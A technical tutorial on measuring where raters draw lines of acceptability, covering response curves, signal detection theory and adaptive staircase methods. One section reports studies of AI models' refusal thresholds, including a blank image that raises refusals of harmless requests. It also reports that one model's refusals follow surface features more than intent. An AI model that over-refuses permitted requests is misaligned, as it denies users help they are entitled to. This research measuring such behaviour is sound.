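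The Spearman-Kärber method can estimate the spread of a rater's limit as well as its mean. It treats each rise in the share of objections from one severity to the next as the proportion of occasions on which the rater's momentary limit lies between the two, and assigns that proportion to their midpoint. In the dataset without slips, for example, 14% of the limits fall between severities 4 and 5, and 34% between 5 and 6. The distribution has a mean of 6.00 and a standard deviation of 1.08, which is slightly too wide because the steps between severities are coarse. But the method works only if the shares run from 0% to 100%. With the two slips, the shares reach only 97%, so the researcher has to decide where to assign the remaining 3%.

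For most purposes, a sensible check is to fit both a curve with lapse rates and a monotone regression. If the two agree on the threshold, its position does not depend on assuming a bell curve. The boundary at which one in a hundred people object will depend on that assumption unless the researcher collects many answers to mild cases.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory offers another way to analyse yes-or-no answers. It requires two classes of case: those that are truly unacceptable and those that are truly acceptable. H, the hit rate, is the share of unacceptable cases to which the rater objects, and F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of acceptable ones. The theory combines them into two quantities:

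d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z reverses Φ, turning a percentage back into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84.1%) is 1. The sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well the answers separate the two classes. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the rater is to object, and a rater with a lower c objects more often to both classes.

Take raters with a spread of 1, and suppose that everyone agrees that cases at severity 5 are acceptable and cases at severity 7 are not:

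| Rater's threshold | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2 | +1 |

In the first row, z(H) is 2 and z(F) is 0, so d' is 2 and c is −1. The raters differ in strictness, which changes only c. A rater with a threshold of 6 and a spread of 2 would have a c of 0 and a d' of 1, because noisier judgments separate the classes less well.

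Substituting the response curve into the definitions shows where these numbers come from. If the acceptable cases lie at severity x₀ and the unacceptable ones at x₁, then

d' = (x₁ − x₀)/s and c = (a − (x₀ + x₁)/2)/s

Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the classes, measured in spreads. The criterion (c) is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to the rater's threshold, in the same unit. Both therefore depend on which cases the researcher chose. With cases at 4 and 8, the rater in the middle row would have a d' of 4 without being any better at telling cases apart. With cases at 7 and 9, the same rater's c would be −2, which would make the rater look very strict.

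The z function also corrects a common error in comparing percentages. For a rater with a threshold of 6 and a spread of 1, making a case one point more severe raises the objection rate by 14 percentage points if the case starts at 4, but by 34 if it starts at 6. Someone who looked only at percentages might wrongly conclude that the same aggravating detail matters more in the second case. In *Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory*, Dillon and Wagers (2019) warn linguists about similar illusions in judgments of how acceptable sentences sound, and recommend signal detection theory partly because it models how people turn an impression into an answer.

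### When nobody knows which cases are truly unacceptable

A researcher studying judgments of acceptability needs a line to sort the cases into these two classes, but that line is what the researcher wants to find. If the researcher draws it at severity 6 and a rater objects to most cases at severity 5, the theory counts those objections as false alarms, even though the rater may just have a lower threshold.

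Methods that perception researchers use to remove the effect of the criterion can also mislead here. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of how faint a light mice can see, has as its aim an estimate of vision that does not depend on the animals' readiness to respond. It also describes an older rival account, high-threshold theory, in which false alarms are random guesses and a formula removes them:

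corrected hit rate = (H − F)/(1 − F)

For the strictest rater in the table, this correction gives 95.4%. It assumes that the rater's objections at severity 5 were guesses, when they reflected the rater's actual standard. A large lapse rate at the lower end of a fitted curve can cause the same error by counting a strict rater's objections as carelessness.

If the aim is to find out how well raters apply a written policy, the policy can supply the two classes. d' then shows how reliably raters tell violations from permitted cases, and c shows whether their errors lean towards objecting or accepting. Without a policy, a researcher could form the classes using only cases on which nearly everyone agrees. The researcher can then use the criterion to compare raters who judged the same cases, but its zero point is still the midpoint of an arbitrary selection. Fitting the response curve is a better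 way to learn where a rater's line lies among recognisable behaviours, because the curve's threshold is already the criterion expressed as a severity.

### Measuring the thresholds of AI models

Researchers now apply the same formulas to AI models, counting a refusal as an objection. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 17 open models that accept both text and images in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. Some of the models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, so there were 22 settings in all. They gave each setting 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, first as text alone and then with a plain white image. Another model labelled each response as a refusal or an answer.

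With text alone, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones. This gives a z(H) of 1.28 and a z(F) of −0.25, so sensitivity (d') is 1.53 and the criterion (c) is −0.52. With the blank image, the refusal rates rose to 96.8% and 74.1%. The criterion fell by 0.73, to −1.25, which means the model was much readier to refuse. Sensitivity fell to 1.19, which means it was somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

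The image clearly moved the criterion in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, refusals of harmful requests dropped from 61.8% to 29.3%. In all 14 settings where refusals clearly changed on both sets of requests, they moved in the same direction on both, as a shift in the criterion predicts. Sensitivity showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. Photographs had much the same effect as the white canvas. Filler text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed the comparison.

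Refusals alone cannot show whether the image makes a model more cautious or makes the requests seem more harmful to it. If a blank image made every request seem one point more severe, refusals would change exactly as they would if the threshold dropped by one point. Zhang and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether the model's judgment of harm changes.

Instructions from the developer have a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The average criterion was 0.553 when the prompt emphasised answering and 0.302 when it emphasised refusing, and all 13 models showed this drop. At a sensitivity of 2.35, close to the average, such a shift raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 73% to 81%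 and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Sensitivity varied little between kinds of prompt. More explicit instructions also made models more likely to refuse but did not reliably increase their sensitivity. The evidence is weaker for the three most advanced models, which received only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, applied signal detection theory to a different question, where each prediction can be checked against what the model did. Four models from 2024 and 2025 first predicted whether they would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. A hit was a correctly predicted refusal. The 300 requests covered ten topics and five levels of harm, each in three wordings. Sensitivity was high, from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Claude Sonnet 4. The criterion ranged from −0.86 for Llama 3.1 405B,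 which predicted far too many refusals, to +0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These values describe the models' predictions of their own behaviour, so they do not show where the models actually draw the line.

Models refused 0.3% of requests at level 3, which Gondil calls borderline, and 57% at level 4, "likely harmful". If the levels were equally spaced, a response curve through these two points would have a threshold of 3.9 and a spread of about a third of a level. The models' line therefore lay well above Gondil's borderline level.

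Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models are rarely split between refusing and answering. The design cannot support this conclusion because each request had three wordings, so the possible refusal rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. A request could fall between 40% and 60% only if an answer was missing or extra. Mixed answers were fairly common for GPT-5.2, which refused some wordings and answered others for 75 of the 300 requests.

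Sometimes responses show too little trend to fit a useful curve. In an experiment in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a model refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of requests at four rising levels of severity. A threshold fitted to these rates would lie far beyond the top of the scale and mean little. According to the researchers, refusal in this model responds more to the surface of a request than to the severity of its intent.

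A model's spread also means something different from a person's. Zhang and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable next word every time, so a model gives nearly the same response whenever it receives the same request. Its inconsistent refusals at one level of severity therefore come mainly from differences between requests, whereas a human rater's spread also includes inconsistency in judging the same case.

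None of these measurements shows where people draw the line. They rely on the test requests' "harmful" and "harmless" labels, and a person might object to some requests labelled harmless. A model's threshold reflects its training and instructions, and even a blank image can shift it. Researchers can learn about people from it only by comparing it with people's own answers. If raters and a model judge the same cases, and the raters' threshold is 6 while the model's is 7, the model will usually help with cases between 6 and 7, which the raters usually reject. The comparison holds only for the system prompt and kind of input tested.

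## Choosing which case to ask about next

Raters tire and cost money, so a researcher has to decide which cases are worth asking about. If a rater has accepted every case at severity 3 and objected to every case at severity 9, more cases at those levels will add little information. Adaptive sampling uses the answers so far to choose the next case. Statisticians and psychophysicists have devised rules for this since the 1940s, and *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures* (Treutwein, 1995) reviews more than twenty of them.

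### How much one judgment reveals

A judgment helps locate the threshold if a different threshold would have made a different answer likely. For example, the rater with a threshold of 6 and a spread of 1 objects to half of the cases at severity 6. If the threshold were 6.1, that share would be 46%. At severity 8, the same change would lower the share only from 97.7% to 97.1%, a difference too small to detect reliably even with hundreds of answers.

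Fisher information, a standard measure in statistics, puts a number on this. For one judgment at severity x it is

I(x) = φ(z)² / (s² · Φ(z) · (1 − Φ(z))), where z = (x − a)/s

and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The top of the fraction grows with the steepness of the response curve at x, and the bottom grows with the randomness of the answer. Answers are most random at the threshold, which counts against asking there. But the curve is also steepest there, and away from the threshold the steepness falls faster than the randomness does.

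| Severity of the case | Information about the threshold, compared with a case at severity 6 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 100% |
| 5 or 7 | 69% |
| 4 or 8 | 21% |
| 3 or 9 | 2% |

Information from separate answers adds up. If all n cases lay exactly at the threshold and the researcher already knew the spread s, the standard error of the estimated threshold would be about 1.25 s/√n. That is 0.125 s after 100 judgments, and halving it would take 400 in total.

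Treutwein gives a more general limit, for the severity at which any chosen share q of answers are objections:

standard error = √(q(1 − q)/n) / (slope of the curve at that point)

After 100 judgments, this gives 0.17 for the 10% point and 0.37 for the 1% point. Matching the precision of the midpoint would therefore take nearly twice as many judgments at 10% and nearly nine times as many at 1%. A researcher can avoid collecting the extra judgments by calculating either point from a fitted curve, but the result then depends on the curve having the right shape.

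Answers about cases at the threshold don't help to estimate the spread, because the objection rate there is 50% whatever the spread is. The most informative cases for estimating the spread lie about 1.6 spreads to either side of the threshold, at severities 4.4 and 7.6 in the example.

### Constant stimuli and the simple staircase

The fitting example in the previous section used the method of constant stimuli, in which earlier answers don't affect which case is asked about next. Its 350 answers at seven severities locate the threshold with a standard error of about 0.106 if the spread is known. About 140 answers at the threshold itself would have given the same standard error. The method wastes even more answers if the researcher has little idea where the threshold lies and has to cover a wide range of severities.

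A staircase needs only a starting severity and a step size. After an objection the next case is one step milder, and after an acceptance it is one step more severe. The table shows ten trials with the example rater, starting at severity 9 with a step of 1.

| Trial | Severity | Chance of an objection | Answer | Next severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 99.9% | objects | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 97.7% | objects | 7 |
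| 3 | 7 | 84.1% | objects | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 50.0% | accepts | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 84.1% | objects | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 50.0% | objects | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 15.9% | accepts | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 50.0% | accepts | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 84.1% | objects | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 50.0% | objects | 5 |

The direction changes at trials 4, 5, 7 and 9, where the severities are 6, 7, 5 and 7. Averaging the severities at these reversals gives an estimate of 6.25. Fitting a response curve with a spread of 1 to all ten answers gives about 5.8. The standard error is nearly 0.5, so ten answers are too few to tell which estimate is better.

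The staircase stays near severity 6 because steps up and steps down are equally likely there. Above 6, objections are more common than acceptances, so the staircase tends to step back down, and the reverse happens below 6. The rule assumes nothing about the shape of the curve except that it rises.

The step size matters more. W. J. Dixon and A. M. Mood, who developed the method in the 1940s to find how hard a blow sets off an explosive, showed that the best step lies between 0.5 and 2.4 times the spread. If the step is much smaller, the staircase takes a long time to leave a bad starting point, and if it is much larger, the staircase jumps back and forth over the informative region. Researchers seldom know the spread in advance, so they often start with large steps and shrink them. *Structural Brain Predictors of Visual Attention Gradient Modulated by Trait Anxiety* (2026), for example, used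 a 50-trial staircase for visual contrast that started with steps of 8 decibels, reduced them after every two reversals to a minimum of 1, and averaged the last six reversals.

### Aiming below the midpoint

The simple staircase finds only the 50% point. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) notes that this makes it unsuitable for tests with two possible answers, one of them correct, because people who perceive nothing still guess right half the time. In judgments of acceptability, the 50% point is meaningful, but a developer may want a lower one.

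One solution is to require several acceptances in a row before moving up, and to move down after a single objection. If the rule requires two acceptances, the staircase settles where the chance of two in a row is one half. Each answer there has a 70.7% chance of being an acceptance and a 29.3% chance of being an objection. Requiring seven acceptances lowers the objection rate to 9.4%.

A weighted staircase moves after every answer but uses unequal steps. It balances where

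q × (step down) = (1 − q) × (step up)

For a 10% objection point, the step down must be nine times the step up. If the step down is 0.9 and the step up is 0.1, ten answers near severity 4.7 will on average include nine acceptances, which raise the level by 0.9 in total, and one objection, which lowers it by 0.9.

Mistaken objections distort the staircase's estimate more when the target objection rate is lower. If a rater wrongly objects to 2% of the cases they find acceptable, a staircase aimed at 10% settles at 4.6 instead of 4.7, which hardly matters. A staircase aimed at 1% fails because this rater's objection rate never drops that low. The level sinks to the bottom of the scale, and the rater appears to tolerate almost nothing.

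### Shrinking the steps

A staircase with fixed steps keeps wandering around the threshold however long it runs. Stochastic approximation, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951, makes the steps smaller as answers accumulate:

next severity = current severity − (c/n) · (Z − q)

Here n is the trial number, Z is 1 for an objection and 0 for an acceptance, q is the target objection rate, and c is a constant that sets the size of the first step. Robbins and Monro proved that, with a suitable c, the sequence converges to the point where the objection rate is q, for any curve that rises throughout. The method doesn't require assuming a bell curve or knowing the spread.

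The choice of c still matters in practice. With a target of 50%, a start at severity 9 and c = 2.5, six objections in a row bring the level down to about 6. With c = 1, the steps shrink so quickly that reaching 6 would take 227 objections in a row. Harry Kesten's 1958 version solves most of this problem. After the first two trials, it shrinks the steps only when the answer switches between objection and acceptance. With c = 1, it would reach 6 after 11 objections in a row.

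Treutwein thought psychophysicists had neglected these methods, and reported preliminary simulations in which Kesten's version did about as well as the best alternatives. The methods are harder to apply to acceptability, because a computer can play a tone at any loudness but a researcher has only a limited stock of requests. Nobody can say with confidence that one request is 0.02 points worse than another, so shrinking the steps doesn't help once they are smaller than the errors in the severity scale.

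### Binary search with unreliable answers

Computer scientists treat the problem as a search through a sorted list. With 1,000 cases in order of severity and a perfectly consistent rater, the researcher asks about the middle case, discards the half that cannot contain the line, and repeats. Ten questions are enough to find the line. But if a real rater gives one wrong answer early on, the researcher discards the half that contains the line and cannot find it with later questions.

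The effect of noise on the search depends on where the noise occurs. Finding one position among 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. If each answer is right 90% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits, so about 19 questions are enough. If each answer is right only 60% of the time, it provides 0.029 bits, and the search takes about 340 questions.

A rater's answers are fairly reliable far from the line and close to coin tosses beside it, and the search spends most of its time beside it. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, therefore use a more modest goal, which Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg proposed in 2007. The search may stop at any point where the objection rate is within a tolerance ε of the target. When ε is small, the number of questions needed is roughly

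2q(1 − q)/ε² · ln(number of cases)

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions, while doubling the number of cases adds only a little.

Gretta and Price's method starts with equal weights on all the gaps between neighbouring cases and repeatedly asks about the case in the middle of the total weight. For a target of 50% and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, an objection multiplies the weights below that case by 1.2 and those above it by 0.8, and an acceptance does the reverse. No single answer rules out a gap. After many questions, a known share of the gaps the search has visited must be good enough, and a simpler search then picks out a good one. In their experiments, for lists of 1,000 cases or more, this needed fewer questions than an ordinary binary search that repeats each question several times, by a factor of 2.3 for a billion cases. Karp and Kleinberg's methods would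 beat simple repetition only for lists longer than any that could exist.

For the example rater, a tolerance of 10 points means any severity between 5.75 and 6.25. Fitting a curve to 100 ideally placed answers would give a 95% interval of about that width, assuming a bell curve with a known spread. The figure of 340 questions is higher because it covers the worst case, in which every case on the list draws objections either 40% or 60% of the time, and because it relies only on the curve rising.

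### QUEST: updating a belief about the threshold

QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, uses that stronger assumption. The researcher supplies the shape of the response curve, its spread s, any lapse rates, and a starting belief about where the threshold lies. After an objection at severity x, the method multiplies the probability of each possible threshold a by Φ((x − a)/s), or by 1 − Φ((x − a)/s) after an acceptance. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

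Suppose the researcher considers five thresholds equally likely and the spread is 1.

| Possible threshold | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 6.0 |
| After an objection at severity 6 | 39% | 34% | 20% | 6% | 1% | 5.0 |
| After an acceptance at severity 5 | 13% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 2% | 5.5 |

Each new case is chosen so that its severity matches the current best estimate of the threshold. The table uses the mean as this estimate, so the third case would have a severity of about 5.5. A later variant called ZEST also uses the mean, but QUEST itself uses the most probable value, which would be 4 after the first objection, at the end of the range. A starting belief that favours the middle prevents most jumps to the end of the range. Treutwein prefers the mean, citing work by Ewen King-Smith and colleagues, who checked every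 possible sequence of answers and found that the mean gave unbiased estimates.

Assuming the wrong spread usually does little harm to the estimated threshold, but it misleads a researcher who stops once the estimate seems precise enough. If the assumed spread is too small, the probabilities concentrate too quickly and the session ends too soon. Treutwein therefore advises assuming a spread that is somewhat too large, and suggests settings that end a yes-or-no session after about 20 trials on average. Even with ideal placement, 20 answers give a standard error of 0.28 spreads.

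Lapses, in which the rater gives the wrong answer by mistake, are more dangerous. If the rater mistakenly accepts a case at severity 9, a version of QUEST that ignores lapses multiplies the odds of a threshold of 9 over a threshold of 6 by about 370. Allowing for a 2% rate of mistaken acceptances reduces that factor to 24. Treutwein cites simulations in which lapse rates of up to 15% caused unacceptable bias in similar methods that ignored them.

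### The psi family: learning threshold and spread together

Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler's psi method of 1999 keeps a probability for every combination of threshold and spread. It chooses the next case by calculating how much each possible case would be expected to teach:

1. It uses the current probabilities to calculate how likely the rater is to object to the case.
2. It works out what the probabilities would become after an objection and after an acceptance.
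3. It measures the uncertainty that would remain in each event by the entropy, −Σ p · log p, which is zero when one combination is certain.
4. It averages the two entropies, weighted by how likely each answer is, and picks the case with the lowest average.

Psi therefore sometimes chooses a case away from the likely threshold. Suppose the threshold is known to be 6, but the spread is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. A case at severity 6 would draw an objection half the time with either spread, so the answer would not help distinguish them. At severity 7.2, the objection rate would be 99% if the spread were 0.5 and 73% if it were 2, so psi would choose a case there or at 4.8, equally far below the threshold.

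That is wasteful for a researcher who wants only the threshold. A variant by Nicolaas Prins, psi-marginal, sums the probabilities over all spreads before calculating the entropy, so information about the spread counts only as far as it helps locate the threshold. Another variant, psi-grid, repeatedly narrows or widens the range of values it considers in response to the answers. These methods depend on the assumed family of curves, and choosing cases based on earlier answers can also distort the estimated spread, as the next section explains.

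### Curves that fall again and raters who answer at random

Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, tested how well such methods work when the assumptions fail. They simulated people using the small difference between their two eyes' views to judge which of two objects is closer. People cannot use this cue if the difference is too small, and some cannot use it if the difference is too large, so for those people accuracy rises and then falls as the difference grows. They compared constant stimuli, ZEST, psi, psi-marginal, psi-grid and a combination of the last two called psi-marg-grid. They gave each method 60, 90 or 120 trials and ran 2,000 simulations for each true threshold.

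When the simulated curve and the curve assumed in the analysis both rose throughout, the adaptive methods had median biases below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for constant stimuli. When the simulated curve rose and then fell but the assumed curve only rose, every method had a median bias above 4,000%, even after 120 trials. Allowing the assumed curve to fall too brought the bias back below 5%. Psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid were again the most precise. With 120 trials, the middle half of their estimates spanned about 15% of the true threshold for both kinds of curve.

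The comparison puts constant stimuli at some disadvantage, because Chopin and colleagues spread the cases over a very wide range and fixed the assumed lapse rate. They acknowledge that fitting the lapse rate would have reduced the bias.

They also simulated participants who answered at random. A method "misses" such a person if it reports a usable threshold.

| Method | Miss rate if it assumes a rising curve | Miss rate if it allows a fall |
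|---|---|---|
| Constant stimuli | below 1.1% | 56% to 63% |
| Psi and psi-grid | below 1.1% | 21% to 33% |
| ZEST, psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid | below 1.1% | about 4% with 60 trials, 1% with 90 and 0.15% with 120 |

The extra flexibility probably lets a method treat a chance run of correct answers as a real rise and fall in the curve. Chopin and colleagues recommend psi-marginal or psi-marg-grid with a curve that can fall, because the flexibility barely worsened these two methods' results with 120 trials.

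The warning about falling curves applies to acceptability too. Suppose a rater objects to half the cases at severity 6 and nearly all at severity 8, but accepts the most extreme requests, at severity 10, because they seem to be jokes. A staircase that starts at 10 records an acceptance, tries to raise the severity, and stays at the top of the scale. The rater then appears to tolerate almost everything, which is more dangerous for an AI system to learn than the opposite error. Starting from the mild end makes this less likely.

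The miss rates are harder to apply to judgments of acceptability. In the simulated task, someone who answers at random is right half the time at every level, which looks like an inability to see the difference. A person judging acceptability at random would object half the time at every level, which fits any threshold with a very large spread. A staircase would wander up and down the scale and still produce an average of its reversals. Ten obvious cases, half harmless and half terrible, are a better test for random answers, because a random responder has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

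### Boundaries in several dimensions

When acceptability depends on several features, the line becomes a curve or surface, and running a separate staircase at each combination of the other features soon takes too many judgments. In *Adaptive nonparametric psychophysics*, Owen, Browder and colleagues (2021) use each answer to update the estimates for similar cases, so the researcher almost never needs to repeat a case exactly. In their simulations, this method needed up to ten times fewer answers than earlier adaptive methods. They also released free software for it called AEPsych.

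Their model replaces the weighted sum of the earlier formula with an unknown smooth function f of all the features, x:

P(objection) = Φ(f(x))

Half the answers are objections where f is 0, and a tenth are where f is −1.28. The starting belief about f is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which cases with similar features are likely to have similar values of f. Updating it with the answers collected so far gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) of f for every case, including cases nobody has judged.

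The task is to find the region where f lies below a chosen level γ (gamma). For a boundary at 10% objections, γ is −1.28. The probability that a case belongs to the region is

π(x) = Φ((γ − μ(x))/σ(x))

If the best estimate for a case is −2 and its standard deviation is 0.5, the probability is 93%. With the same estimate and a standard deviation of 2, it is only 64%.

A simple rule for choosing the next case, called the straddle, gives each candidate the score

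−|μ(x) − γ| + 1.96 · σ(x)

and picks the highest. It favours cases that seem close to the boundary or that are very uncertain. A case with an estimate of −1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 lies almost on the boundary but scores only 0.57. A case with an estimate of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 scores 1.22, so the rule picks that one. Uncertainty is usually greatest at the edges of the range, where there are neighbours on only one side, so the straddle tends to ask about too many extreme combinations.

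Look-ahead rules, like psi, score each case by what each possible answer would change. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, derived exact formulas for how one yes-or-no answer would change π at any other point, which allow a case to be chosen in about a second. A local rule counts only the change at the case itself, while a global rule adds up the changes over the whole space and so gives higher scores to cases that also settle the status of many others.

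With two features, all the rules designed to find boundaries beat an even spread of cases chosen without regard to the answers, and the straddle and one local rule were among the best. With six or eight features, the local rules and the straddle often did no better than the even spread, and sometimes did much worse. One local rule placed 99% of its cases near an edge in the six-feature test, compared with 47% for the even spread. The best global rules performed well throughout. Letham and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on a real visual test. They recommend always including an even spread in such comparisons because it did surprisingly well. A team with many features and no specialist software is therefore better off spreading its cases evenly than using a poor adaptive rule.

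A completely free f can also rise and fall where it should only rise. Keeley, Letham and colleagues (2023), in *A Semi-Parametric Model for Decision Making in High-Dimensional Sensory Discrimination Tasks*, keep the S-shaped curve along one dimension and let its threshold and slope vary smoothly with the other features. In the notation of the earlier sections, this is

P(objection) = Φ((x − a(u))/s(u))

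where x is severity and u stands for everything else about the case. On a simulated task with eight features, it needed fewer answers than a free Gaussian process. The formula also suits acceptability, where a rater may have one threshold for questions about locks and another for questions about proteins. It requires a severity scale that keeps its order within each subject.

Raters can supply more than a yes or no. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (Wu, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) fits a single f to several kinds of data at once. One kind is prior knowledge about obvious cases. In a study of virtual-reality headsets, the researchers added the constraint that people cannot detect a camera displacement of zero and nearly always detect the largest ones. This located the boundary better than adding invented answers at the same points. Early experiments suggested that very strict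 constraints could make the model too rigid to learn from new answers.

Confidence ratings are the other kind of data. Five people felt pairs of 3D-printed surfaces, said which was rougher, and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Adding the ratings improved predictions for four of the five. The fifth person gave the highest rating almost half the time, so that person's ratings carried little information. A researcher could ask raters how sure they are that a request is unacceptable, but should check that the raters use the whole scale.

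### From perception to acceptability

Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on perception. Vision researchers still use staircases routinely, and *Learning to Observe* (2019) used QUEST to find how large a change in an object's brightness people notice in a photograph. Tests of psi variants and Gaussian-process boundaries used simulated observers and tasks involving vision and touch. The closest to a value judgment is a study by Wu and colleagues, in which one of the researchers compared 472 pairs of videos and chose the robot that walked more naturally. Confidence ratings improved the predictions there too, but the evidence comes from one person, who chose between options and did not judge whether either was acceptable.

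In their headset study, Wu and colleagues avoided asking whether a camera position looked acceptable, because people's criteria for such answers vary so much. A study of acceptability, however, measures those criteria.

The safety studies in the earlier sections (PluriHarms, RefusalBench and Gondil's experiment) all used fixed sets of requests rather than adaptive sampling, which makes them closer to the method of constant stimuli.

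Adaptive methods should still save judgments on such tasks, since the argument about information holds for any yes-or-no answer that follows a response curve. But two of their assumptions are less secure here than in perception research. The first is that the rater's standard stays fixed. A long run of borderline cases may shift it, as a later section discusses. The second is that each case's labelled severity is correct. If errors in the scale raise the apparent spread from 1 to 1.3, as in the earlier example, the best possible standard error after 100 judgments rises from 0.125 to 0.16, which is the same loss of precision as losing 40 of the 100 answers.

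## Statistical bias from choosing cases adaptively

Adaptive sampling requires fewer judgments, but it can bias later calculations because earlier answers determine which cases come next. An estimate is biased if it would be wrong on average over many repetitions of the same procedure, and the standard error does not measure this. The problem mostly doesn't affect a single rater's threshold, but it does affect the spread, curves that combine several raters, estimates based on a mistaken model, and error rates measured on the selected cases.

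### Curves that come out too steep

Suppose a computer simulates 10,000 simple staircases of 100 trials each, starting at the threshold of a rater whose true response curve is known, and fits a curve to the answers from each staircase. The median fitted slope is about 10% too steep if the step is 0.42 times the spread of the true curve, and about 20% too steep if the step is half that size. Psychophysicists call this error slope bias. The midpoints are nearly right in both cases. Slope estimates are worse with shorter staircases. With 50 trials and the smaller step, a quarter of the fitted slopes are more than twice the true one.

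With 30 trials and the larger step, the median estimated slope is 1.38 times the true slope. For the example rater, the fitted spread would be 0.72 instead of 1. This error hardly affects the midpoint, but its effect grows towards the mild end of the scale, where a cautious developer would want to set the boundary.

| Objection rate the developer wants | Correct boundary | Boundary from the fitted curve | Actual objection rate there |
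|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 50% |
| 10% | 4.72 | 5.07 | 18% |
| 1% | 3.67 | 4.31 | 4.6% |

A developer who wanted one objection in ten would get almost one in five, and could not detect the mistake from the fitted curve.

Other ways of analysing the answers don't avoid the bias. At a severity where the true objection rate is 20%, monotone regression estimates 8% on average after ten trials. So when the data come from a staircase, comparing a fitted curve with a monotone regression, as advised earlier, gives false reassurance about the slope. The Spearman-Kärber method does worse than curve fitting. After 30 trials, its median slope estimate is 1.67 times the true slope.

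Stochastic approximation, which shrinks the steps as answers accumulate, makes the bias worse. Its estimated curves are about twice as steep as the true one, and the error is the same after 30 trials as after 10. A staircase with fixed steps keeps returning to severities some way from the threshold, so later answers there dilute the effect of early chance answers. Shrinking steps make these returns rarer. If the example rater's spread appeared to be 0.5, the estimated 10% boundary would be 5.36, where the rater actually objects 26% of the time.

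### Where the extra steepness comes from

The slope estimate is biased because an answer affects whether the researcher collects another answer at the same severity. Having few cases far from the threshold makes the estimate imprecise but doesn't push it in one direction.

The smallest example has at most two trials. The example rater objects to 15.9% of cases at severity 5. A researcher shows the rater one case at that severity, and a second only if the rater objects to the first.

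| Answers at severity 5 | Probability | Estimated objection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, so no second case | 84.1% | 0% |
| Objects, then accepts | 13.4% | 50% |
| Objects both times | 2.5% | 100% |

The estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 9.2%, well below the true rate. This happens because the researcher asks about a second case only after an objection, and an acceptance in that case lowers the estimate. If the researcher instead asks again only after an acceptance at severity 7, the average estimate there is 90.8%, above the true rate of 84.1%. A curve through these two averages has a spread of 0.75.

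A staircase follows a weaker version of the same rule. Below the threshold, an objection sends it to a milder case, but acceptances are common there, so it soon climbs back through the severity it just left. An acceptance sends it up towards the threshold, where it may stay for a while. Cases below the threshold are therefore retested more often after an objection than after an acceptance, and the reverse holds above the threshold.

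A related bias affects severities that the staircase never reaches. If it starts at 6 and the rater accepts, the next case is at 7 and severity 5 has no answers. The observed objection rate at 6 is then zero, so a fitted curve that can only rise must also be zero at 5. Severity 5 is tested only if the rater objects at 6, which happens 50% of the time. The rater then objects at 5 15.9% of the time, so after two trials the average estimate for severity 5 is 50% of 15.9%, or about 8%.

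Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, give a general formula for the bias at any one severity:

bias = −Cov(T, p̂)/E(T)

Here T is the number of answers collected at that severity, p̂ is the share of them that are objections, E(T) is the average of T over many repetitions, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if T and p̂ tend to be high together. In the two-trial example, E(T) is 1.16 and the covariance is 0.077, so the bias is −0.067, the gap between 15.9% and 9.2%. If the researcher fixes T in advance, the covariance and the bias are both zero. Longer staircases with fixed steps are less biased because E(T) grows as answers accumulate.

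### Getting an honest slope

One remedy is to collect two judgments at every severity the staircase visits. The first decides where the staircase goes next, and only the second enters the fitted curve. In simulations with ten such pairs, the first judgments gave an average estimate of 23% at a severity where the true objection rate was 33%. The second judgments gave 30% to 36%, depending on how the analysis filled in severities without data. Both sets of judgments came from the same severities, so the concentration of cases near the threshold isn't the cause of the bias.

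The second judgment should be about a different case, so that the rater can't repeat a remembered answer and a misplaced request doesn't distort both answers in the same way. With this method, half of the judgments no longer contribute to the curve, so its standard errors are about 1.4 times as large. The first answers still help to locate the threshold, because the researcher can average the severities the staircase visited.

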